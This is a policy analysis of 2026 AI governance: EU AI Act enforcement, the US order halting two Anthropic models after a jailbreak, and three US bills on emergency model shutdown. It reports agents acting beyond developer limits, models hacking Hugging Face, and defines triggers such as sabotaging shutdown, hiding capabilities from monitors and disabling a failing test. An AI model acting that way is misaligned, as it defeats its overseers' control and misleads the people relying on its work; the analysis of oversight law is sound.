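Independent experts drew up a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to help providers show that they comply with the Act. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. The code's safety chapter goes further than the Act's explicit text. Signatories agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to continue developing or using a model only if they judge those risks acceptable. They report to the AI Office on how they have used the model, including to build other models.

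The AI Office may learn about internal use of a model that it has no clear power to restrict. The Commission enforces the Act, not the code of practice. It can take a signatory's commitments into account when setting a fine, but a developer that breaks a promise about something outside the Act's scope has probably not infringed the Act. If the developer offers the same promise as a formal commitment under Article 93, the Commission could make it binding, at least for a model that the Act already covers.

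### The first four months of enforcement

The procedural rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's powers began, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. By then the Commission had recruited a full panel of 60 experts, appointed the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

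The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a December 2026 analysis by Mätzler, dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how providers monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission did not name the recipients of the safety requests, though they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models.

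The letters' title, "Simple request for information", has caused some confusion, but it doesn't seem to make the requests optional. A company can ignore a simple request about certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises, though it can be fined for a false answer. For general-purpose models, however, the provider "shall supply" the information under Article 91, and Article 101 allows a fine if it doesn't.

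The Commission toughened its language in September after AI agents had acted outside the limits their developers had set. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier telling providers on 11 September to "get their house in order". Regnier added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. The Commission was also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

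By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Arab48 reports that the replies concerned safety and security, whereas Mondaq links the figure to the copyright requests. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that the EU had enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control and that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation, a formal request for measures or a fine by early December. Providers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the Act.

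## The June 2026 US order against two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to switch off its two newest models worldwide, under an order that lasted 18 days. The United States has no law written for withdrawing a dangerous AI model from use. The department relied instead on export-control law, which exists to keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries. The European Commission could not enforce its own rules for general-purpose models until seven weeks after the order was issued.

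### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers (smaller AI systems) that block requests for help with hacking.

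The government knew the release was coming. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary national-security vetting of advanced models for up to a month before release, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*. Anthropic worked with the government to test Fable 5. Officials approved the launch, according to a person close to the company cited in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report.

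Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials learned of this and contacted Anthropic on Friday 12 June.

Accounts of the calls conflict. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source familiar with the calls says the company dismissed the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic says the callers gave no details and only asked the company to take down Fable 5 within 90 minutes. A formal letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company disabled both models that night.

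By Monday, Anthropic's engineers were negotiating at the Commerce Department. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "trusted" organisations listed in an annex to his second letter, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable 5 the next day.

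### How a limit on foreigners became a halt for everyone

Under the US "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If a model is controlled technology, a company in San Francisco may need a licence before letting an Indian engineer on a work visa use it.

In his letter, Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere, "until further notice", according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. He also threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order allowed Americans in the United States to keep using both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company cut off access for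 everyone.

The severity of the order therefore depended on Anthropic's customer records. A developer that had checked every user's passport could have kept serving Americans, including any American criminals who knew the jailbreak. If officials were worried about hackers in general, the order worked only because Anthropic couldn't block non-Americans alone.

Export law also applied to use of the models inside Anthropic, which the EU's AI Act may not. But the order cut off access only for Anthropic's foreign employees and did not stop its American employees from using the models internally.

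The letter cited two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq. The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it. The second lets the department inform a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

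Commerce often sends similar "is-informed" letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the department using them to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The Anthropic letter instead covered every foreigner, including citizens of allied countries.

It was also doubtful that giving customers remote access to the models counted as an export. A customer sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, but the model stays on the servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that using software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. The government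 can reply that a foreign spy gains most of the benefit of a hacking model just by using it. That is a better argument for passing the bill than for acting as if it were already law.

### Was the jailbreak serious?

Lutnick's letter mentioned the risk of foreign military-intelligence use but gave no facts to support it. Anthropic understood the real concern to be the jailbreak, and replied that the technique had exposed only minor, previously known flaws. When it then tested other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, Chinese military intelligence would have had little need for Fable 5 to find these flaws or write the exploit.

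Anthropic also argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so recalling models over jailbreaks this narrow would stop nearly all new releases in the industry.

Fox Business gives a more alarming account, in which Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. That would have been very serious, because only Fable 5's safeguards kept those abilities from the public. But the government has published no evidence for this account, and the public evidence, most of which comes from Anthropic, favours the company. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong.

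The case for stopping Mythos 5 was weaker. It already had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected cyber defenders, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards revealed little new about Mythos 5. Withdrawing it took a tool away from those defenders. Axios reports that the loss also held back the cyber capabilities of American allies.

### What the government got in return

Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

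When Lutnick lifted the order, he listed three commitments by Anthropic, which Mint quotes. The company would look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. In its own post, Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to major new models and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

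The undertaking about future models covers much more than the jailbreak, and it leaves open whether the government may delay a release. Lutnick's list also includes no penalty. The practical sanction is probably another letter. In his letter of 26 June, he had reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements "should circumstances change", as Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported.

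OpenAI delayed the full public launch of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. No order required this. Under Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, a request should be more persuasive two weeks after a competitor has had to shut down its best models, though OpenAI might have agreed anyway.

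OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but objected to "the government picking the customers". He has a point, because a list of approved customers lets officials favour some businesses over their competitors, while a safety test can apply the same standard to every developer. There may be good reasons to give defenders a dangerous model first, but then the government should publish the criteria for getting on the list.

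### How the order compares with an intervention ladder

The legal trigger for the order was the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, but the order gave developers no test they could apply to their own models beforehand. It was unclear how capable a model or how broad a jailbreak had to be before Commerce would act. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress asked whether the department had judged other models by the same standard and whether it had followed the interagency and public-notice process for controlling emerging technologies.

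They also asked whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. The phone call preceded the order, but a request to withdraw a model within 90 minutes is hardly milder than an order. The dispute ended with a new classifier, and the government could have sought such a fix at the start by sending Anthropic the Amazon report and giving it a few days to block the technique. If waiting seemed too risky, it could have asked for tighter limits on cybersecurity work in the meantime.

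Anthropic had to comply immediately, but the letter set no expiry date for the restrictions and no deadline for Commerce to review them. The members of Congress had to ask what would persuade the department to lift the restrictions, and who would decide.

Commerce didn't publish the letter or its reasons when it acted, so the public learned about them from Anthropic and from reporters who had seen copies. Some secrecy was sensible, because a detailed description of a working jailbreak would help attackers. But the department could have described the type of capability that worried it without explaining how the jailbreak worked.

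No judge approved the order in advance. The legal challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers under export law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, which probably left little for a court to stop. Anthropic chose to comply and negotiate. A developer in that position has good reason not to sue, because it needs goodwill from the same officials for its next release.

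The government still has a reasonable defence. On 12 June it couldn't be sure how far the jailbreak went, and it is much easier to restore access to a model than to undo a wave of cyberattacks. It acted three days after the release, whereas Swiss supervisors spent years asking Credit Suisse to fix its controls. The models were back within three weeks, with a stronger safeguard. Just Security points out that, without broader safety legislation, Commerce may have had no option except a one-off private directive.

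But this is a better defense of the first few days than of all 18 days. Anthropic said on the first evening that other public models could find the same flaws, and the government's own testers could presumably have checked this claim quickly. A short emergency halt that expired unless the department gave reasons for continuing it would have been just as fast.

### The Pentagon's earlier use of a borrowed power

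The government's failure to explain its reasons also encouraged speculation that it was targeting Anthropic. A few months earlier, the Pentagon had used another law made for a different purpose against the company.

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had been using Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but it wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met with Anthropic on 24 February 2026 and gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", treating it as a danger to national security, and cut it off from government work. Or he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense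 Production Act to make it supply the model without restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

The first statute, section 3252, is meant to stop adversaries from sabotaging military computer systems. On 27 August, the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. Two days later, the memo's author emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

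On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how the court distinguished the two laws.

| Issue | California district court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person", even without hostile intent |
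| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Milder measures | No evidence that the Pentagon considered any | The Pentagon had shown that none was available |
| Missed procedural steps | Harmful to Anthropic | Harmless |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, two votes to one |

The appeals court's view of the risk is understandable, because a military buyer doesn't have to think a developer is a saboteur to worry that its model will refuse an instruction during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the dissent would have required malicious intent under this law too. Anthropic had challenged the ruling by mid-November.

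Powers borrowed from other areas of law come with safeguards designed for other situations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suggested that section 3252 probably lacks the usual advance hearing because most hostile suppliers would be foreign and have no constitutional right to one. An American AI company does have that right. Export law has the same problem. A private letter that takes effect immediately is a sensible way to warn about one suspicious buyer, but a much less sensible way to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users.

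Overlapping laws also weaken the courts' control. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government had to win only once to create risks for everyone involved. Careful limits in a new AI law could likewise fail if officials could still use an older law, so some draft bills would make their own procedure exclusive.

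## Three US drafts for emergency orders: who decides and when a court reviews

The Commerce Department relied on export law in June 2026 because Congress had never passed a law for halting a dangerous AI model. Three American drafts from the second half of 2026 would create one. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act are bills in the House of Representatives, and the third is a draft by Anthropic that the company has privately shown to members of Congress. None was law as of December 2026. They differ mainly on whether an official should be able to halt a model before a judge has seen the evidence.

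### What counts as an imminent catastrophic risk

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a U.S. House bill. Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a very harmful incident. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, and it must come about in one of these ways:

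- The model gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

These figures describe how severe the harm would be, but the bill gives no figure for how likely it must be. Suppose testers think a model has a one in 1,000 chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people this year. The expected toll is ten deaths, and the bill leaves the secretary to decide whether that risk is "material".

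The word "imminent" is just as open to interpretation. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Taken literally, this means the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A secretary could argue that a model able to help make a deadly virus presents a risk today, even if nobody is known to be trying. A judge might prefer the ordinary meaning of "imminent" and ask for signs that an attack was close. The literal reading makes section 8 an early-intervention power, while the ordinary one would reserve it mainly for emergencies. Congress would do well to specify which it wants.

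The bill also excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in much the same form, but only if the source is not a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore could not use this exclusion by showing, as Anthropic did in June, that a competitor's model gives the same answers. The developer could still argue that the definition does not cover help available from several public models.

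### Who is covered, and who raises the alarm

The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. That is ten times the EU's threshold, so a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations would face the EU's strictest duties but none of the bill's.

The secretary could issue an emergency order to any developer of a frontier model. The developer's other duties would depend on its size class, which the bill measures over the previous 36 months, counting affiliated companies.

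| Size class | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an annual auditor; report regularly on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier |

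A developer has to meet both the revenue and the spending test to move up a class. A developer that spent $20 billion but had no revenue would therefore stay in the smallest class. The secretary could halt its model, but would have no auditor or verifier inside the company to warn that the model was dangerous.

The verifiers, which the bill calls independent verification organisations, would need a licence from the Commerce Department. They would report at least every six months on whether, given a developer's precautions, the expected benefits of its models outweigh their catastrophic risks. Their work would cover internal use as well as public release. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours.

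Verifiers would have good reason to report problems, because the department must revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The secretary has less reason to respond to a referral, because he or she doesn't have to act on it or give reasons for ignoring it. The secretary may also act without one. State attorneys general can sign up to receive the verifiers' reports and referrals, which would at least make a warning harder to conceal.

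### What an order could stop

An order under section 8 could restrict all or part of a model's development, deployment or internal use. The secretary could, for example, let a developer finish training a model but forbid connecting it to the company's own code. Another order might allow internal use only while the weights stay on specially secured machines. The European Commission may not have these powers under the AI Act, at least for a model that has never left the company.

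An order would also cover fine-tuned or merged versions of the model, and any new model the developer trains largely on the original's outputs after receiving the order. It would bind affiliates and successor companies too, along with anyone who knowingly helps the developer get around it.

Each order must describe the dangerous circumstances, set a timetable for compliance and state what would lead the secretary to lift it. If the developer could fix the problem, the order must also describe the fix. The secretary must lift the order once the developer has met the stated criteria or the imminent risk has gone. A developer that thinks either condition has been met can apply to have the order lifted, and the secretary has 14 days to answer.

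A company that disobeys an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. That may matter little to a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, which takes in about $55 million a day. The bill's criminal penalties are more likely to deter, because anyone who wilfully breaks an order, or directs someone else to, could go to prison for up to ten years. Credit Suisse paid billions in fines without reforming, but its managers faced little personal risk.

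### The calendar of an order

The secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary must first notify the developer and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too pressing. In that case, the secretary must explain the decision in writing and promptly afterwards give the developer a chance to fix the problem.

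A final order needs a full written finding, and the secretary must issue it while a provisional order is still in force.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | Deadline for sending Congress a copy, if the secretary issued the order on day 0 |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the secretary's decision, if the request arrived on day 10 |
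| 45 | The provisional order lapses if no final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the secretary has renewed it |

A developer that asks for a hearing on day 1 is entitled to a decision by day 31. If the secretary rules that day, the provisional order lapses by day 38 unless a final order has replaced it, so asking early can shorten the provisional order by a week. If the developer never asks, the secretary can issue a final order as soon as the ten days have passed or wait until day 45.

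The timetable gives the secretary a strong reason not to delay. Once a developer has asked for a hearing, the secretary cannot issue a final order without ruling on the request. If the secretary has not ruled by day 45, the provisional order lapses, and the secretary cannot issue another like it without materially different facts. Final orders last 90 days. The secretary can renew them repeatedly, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at the time.

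The hearing has limited independence because the secretary, or an officer the secretary has chosen, hears the case. The secretary must still show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it.

### When a court can step in

Ordinary court review begins only after the secretary issues a final order, which could come any time between about day 11 and day 45. The developer can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which has exclusive jurisdiction and must set a schedule within ten days of the suit. The bill directs the court to act quickly but sets no deadline for a judgment.

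The order stays in force while the developer challenges it. Courts often suspend a government decision temporarily if the challenger will probably win and would suffer serious harm by waiting. Under this bill, the court could suspend a final order only if it found the order arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. That seems to require the court to rule on whether the order is lawful before the developer can get any relief. The Carige litigation showed why a fast hearing on suspension matters, and this wording could make that hearing nearly useless.

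A provisional order that lapses without a final order would apparently never receive ordinary court review. The June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a similar order under section 8 could begin and end without any judge considering whether the evidence was good enough.

The exception lets a court hear constitutional claims at any stage, but only claims that section 8, or the secretary's structure or authority under the bill, violates the Constitution. A developer's claim that the secretary was punishing it for its political views would fall outside the exception, because it challenges the secretary's motive rather than the law. A federal court in California found in August 2026 that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in this way. Judges are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims, so they might hear such a case anyway. Congress could remove the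 doubt by adding claims about individual orders to the exception.

### The clause against borrowed powers

Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only under section 8. A restriction imposed without following that section's procedure would be unenforceable, and the developer could challenge it directly in court. No other law would authorize such a restriction unless it expressly mentioned section 8.

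This would stop officials from using export or procurement law as a quicker route to the same result, but only if they admit what they are doing. The commerce secretary's letter in June relied on the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models. A future secretary could send the same letter and deny that it had anything to do with catastrophic risk. The developer would then have to prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the reason, and would probably need documents that only the government has.

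The clause also prevents any other department from stepping in on the same ground if the commerce secretary refuses to act on a real danger.

### A required off switch

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). They were responding to OpenAI's disclosure that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a large online library of AI models and code.

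The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would first require developers to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. This is sensible, because an order to stop a model is useless if the company cannot stop it quickly. EU banks write recovery plans for much the same reason.

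The homeland security secretary, who would run the scheme, must also consider requiring a graduated set of measures:

- slowing the model down, or limiting users' access or the model's computing power
- disabling a particular capability
- suspending the model
- shutting it down
- moving operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version

These measures come closer to an intervention ladder than anything in section 8 of the FRONTIER Act. A developer would use them when there was evidence of a credible risk, and match them to how severe and immediate it was. Moving customers to an earlier version could matter a great deal if a hospital or power company depended on the model. But the secretary only has to consider requiring this framework, and the bill doesn't tie each measure to its own trigger.

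The secretary's power to issue emergency orders has a different condition. A "covered incident" must already have occurred, outside structured testing. The bill recognises four kinds:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, which kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
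- The model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

This trigger is both broader and narrower than the FRONTIER Act's. It is broader because three of the four incidents don't require any harm. Under a literal reading, a coding assistant that quietly disabled a failing test to make its work look finished might have pursued an unintended goal. The secretary's response must be proportionate, which should rule out a national shutdown over a disabled test, but the developer would still depend on the secretary's judgment.

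The trigger is narrower because a credible warning isn't enough. If evaluators found that a model could reliably guide an amateur through making a bioweapon, the secretary would probably have to wait until somebody died, since a model that follows a murderer's instructions isn't pursuing a goal of its own. The exemption for structured testing is also likely to be disputed. If a model began misbehaving in a test and then broke into outside computers, the developer might argue that the whole episode was part of the test. The government would answer that the bill's definition of red-teaming, the main kind of structured testing, requires a controlled environment.

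The bill applies to companies that offer outsiders access to an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A developer that kept all its models for its own staff would not be covered. If it sold some models and kept a stronger one back, it could dispute whether the stronger one was covered. The secretary would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the law's enactment, and could then extend them to models kept for internal use.

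### Two days to object

A developer that receives an order under the AI Kill Switch Act has 48 hours to ask the homeland security secretary to reconsider. The secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The developer also has 60 days from the order to file a petition with the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The text doesn't require it to wait for the secretary's answer before filing, so a judge could see the case within days.

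Asking for reconsideration does not suspend the order, and the government could fine a developer that disobeys up to $20 million a day. Fines for breaking the bill's other rules would be up to $2 million a day. The government must give the developer notice and a chance for a hearing before imposing either fine.

The weakest part of the bill is how an order ends. The bill sets no expiry date for orders, no criteria for lifting them and no requirement to renew them. If the appeals court were slow, a developer could fix its model in a week and still have no right to a decision on whether it could switch the model back on.

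### Anthropic's draft puts the judge first

Anthropic has lobbied for a law under which only a judge could suspend a model. Politico revealed the draft on 16 October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, and the company confirmed that the proposal follows a policy framework it published earlier that year.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask the federal district court in Washington, D.C., for an order to halt a model, even after concluding that the model posed an imminent risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. No other federal agency could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. Both House bills instead provide for court review after an order is issued.

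Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. But the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The reported list omits chemical and nuclear weapons, which the FRONTIER Act includes. Outside evaluators, registered with the department, would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers might pay the evaluators who examine them, but could not make that pay depend on the result.

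Anthropic's policy framework has a better size test in one respect, because it counts research spending as well as revenue. It would cover developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A developer that met the spending threshold but had no sales would be covered, whereas the FRONTIER Act would put it in the smallest class.

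### Should a judge decide before or after?

The three drafts divide the work between officials and judges as follows.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
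| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred | Imminent risk from a shorter list of causes |
| When a court is involved | After the final order, except for constitutional claims | As soon as the developer petitions | Before the model is suspended |

The House bills allow faster action, at least once their triggers are met, but prior court approval doesn't have to take months. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reported that a judge blocked the government's ban on Anthropic's products on 26 March 2026, after the company sued that month over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. American judges can also issue temporary restraining orders within a day or so, and in urgent cases before hearing the other side. Anthropic's draft might therefore delay an order by a few days, most of which the department would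 spend preparing its evidence.

Whether a few days' wait for a judge matters depends on how dangerous the model might be and how long a mistaken order would last. Suppose officials think there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, in which case it would do an average of $1 billion of damage each day it stays in use. Halting it costs the developer and its customers $50 million a day. If a judge takes three days to approve a halt, the expected damage is 5% of $3 billion, or $150 million. If the government halts the model at once and a court takes 45 days to correct a mistake, the expected cost of a mistaken halt is 95% of $2.25 billion, or about $2.1 billion, so waiting for the judge is much cheaper.

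Acting first would cost about $143 million, slightly less than waiting, if the court could correct a mistake in three days instead of 45. It would also cost less than waiting if a dangerous model did $100 billion of damage a day, because three days of waiting would then cost $15 billion. These numbers are invented, and the comparison assumes that the court always gets the right answer. Still, the comparison suggests that the FRONTIER Act's long wait for a court is a bigger problem than letting the secretary act first.

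Who bears the burden of proof may matter more than when a court reviews the order. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a judge that the danger was real. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have to persuade a judge that the secretary's final order was arbitrary or unlawful, and courts tend to defer to agencies on technical questions. Evidence about a new model's abilities will often be ambiguous, so whichever side has the burden of proof will often lose. Requiring a court's approval beforehand would therefore produce fewer mistaken halts but more missed dangers.

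Requiring a judge's approval has weaknesses too. Few judges can assess a claim that a model has learned to evade its monitors, and in an emergency most of the evidence would come from the department's own testers. A judge who feared being blamed for a catastrophe might approve almost anything. Prior approval would still force officials to write down their evidence and swear to it before the model was taken offline, a step they skipped in June.

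Prior approval is also the strongest protection against political abuse. The president can dismiss the commerce secretary at will, and the FRONTIER Act lets the secretary overrule the department's AI security chief. The secretary could also restrict a model for "particular persons", so an order could deny access to some customers while favoured competitors kept it. OpenAI's chief executive complained of something similar in June, when the government influenced who could use GPT-5.6. The duty to notify Congress within three days would help to expose abuse. But the secretary would have to publish only the final orders, not the provisional ones, which could cause most of the harm.

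Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a hostile official could issue an order on looser grounds and with no end date, though the developer could go to court sooner. In either case, the mere threat of an order might make a company give way in an unrelated dispute.

None of the drafts does much to prevent the opposite abuse, where officials protect a developer they like. President Trump regards the AI industry as an engine of the stock market and has bristled at anything that might hinder it, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A secretary who shared that view could ignore every referral from a verifier. Under Anthropic's draft, the court could not intervene, because only the Commerce Department could bring a case. The Basel Committee asks bank supervisors to record their reasons for not acting, and any of these drafts could easily include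 the same rule.

A better design might let the secretary halt a model immediately, but only for about a week unless a judge extended the order. That would keep most of the speed of the House bills and most of the protection in Anthropic's draft.

### High thresholds and a missing middle

Some critics think any such power would do more harm than good. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, reported in July 2026 that restrictions on Anthropic could reduce competition in the AI market. MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute* (2026) describes a letter, cited by the service, warning that no serious investor could build around a market where the government blacklists American companies. An investor has reason to worry if one official can shut down a company's main product overnight.

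The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act deny that they want to hold the technology back. "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should," Moran said in *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), a news story republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu. A stronger reply is that investors already face the risk of the government halting a model. It halted Anthropic's models without any of these laws, and a published trigger with fixed deadlines would be easier to plan around than a surprise letter. This reply works better for the FRONTIER Act than for the AI Kill Switch Act, whose orders could last indefinitely.

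Other critics think the thresholds are too high. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that the thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people are demanding, and that a company subject to the law wrote the draft. Baker Botts adds that no incident the leading labs have disclosed has caused damage on that scale. A government that waited for such damage would act far too late.

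The thresholds in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft are based on the harm a model might do, so an incident that hurts nobody can still be evidence of that risk. The FRONTIER Act used the same figures three months before Anthropic's draft, and California's SB 53 has similar language, so the figures don't suggest that Anthropic wrote itself an easy rule. The draft's narrower list of causes and its need for a judge are better reasons to suspect that. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports.

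The secretary could do little below the threshold for stopping a model, though a high threshold is defensible for that power. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that finds a serious weakness recommends corrective action. The developer has 14 days to say how it will address the weakness, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The section on verifiers penalises the developer for failing to reply, but does not clearly penalise it for refusing to make the changes. Later regulations might require developers to make them, and the developer would still have to follow its own published safety framework or risk fines of up to $1 million a day.

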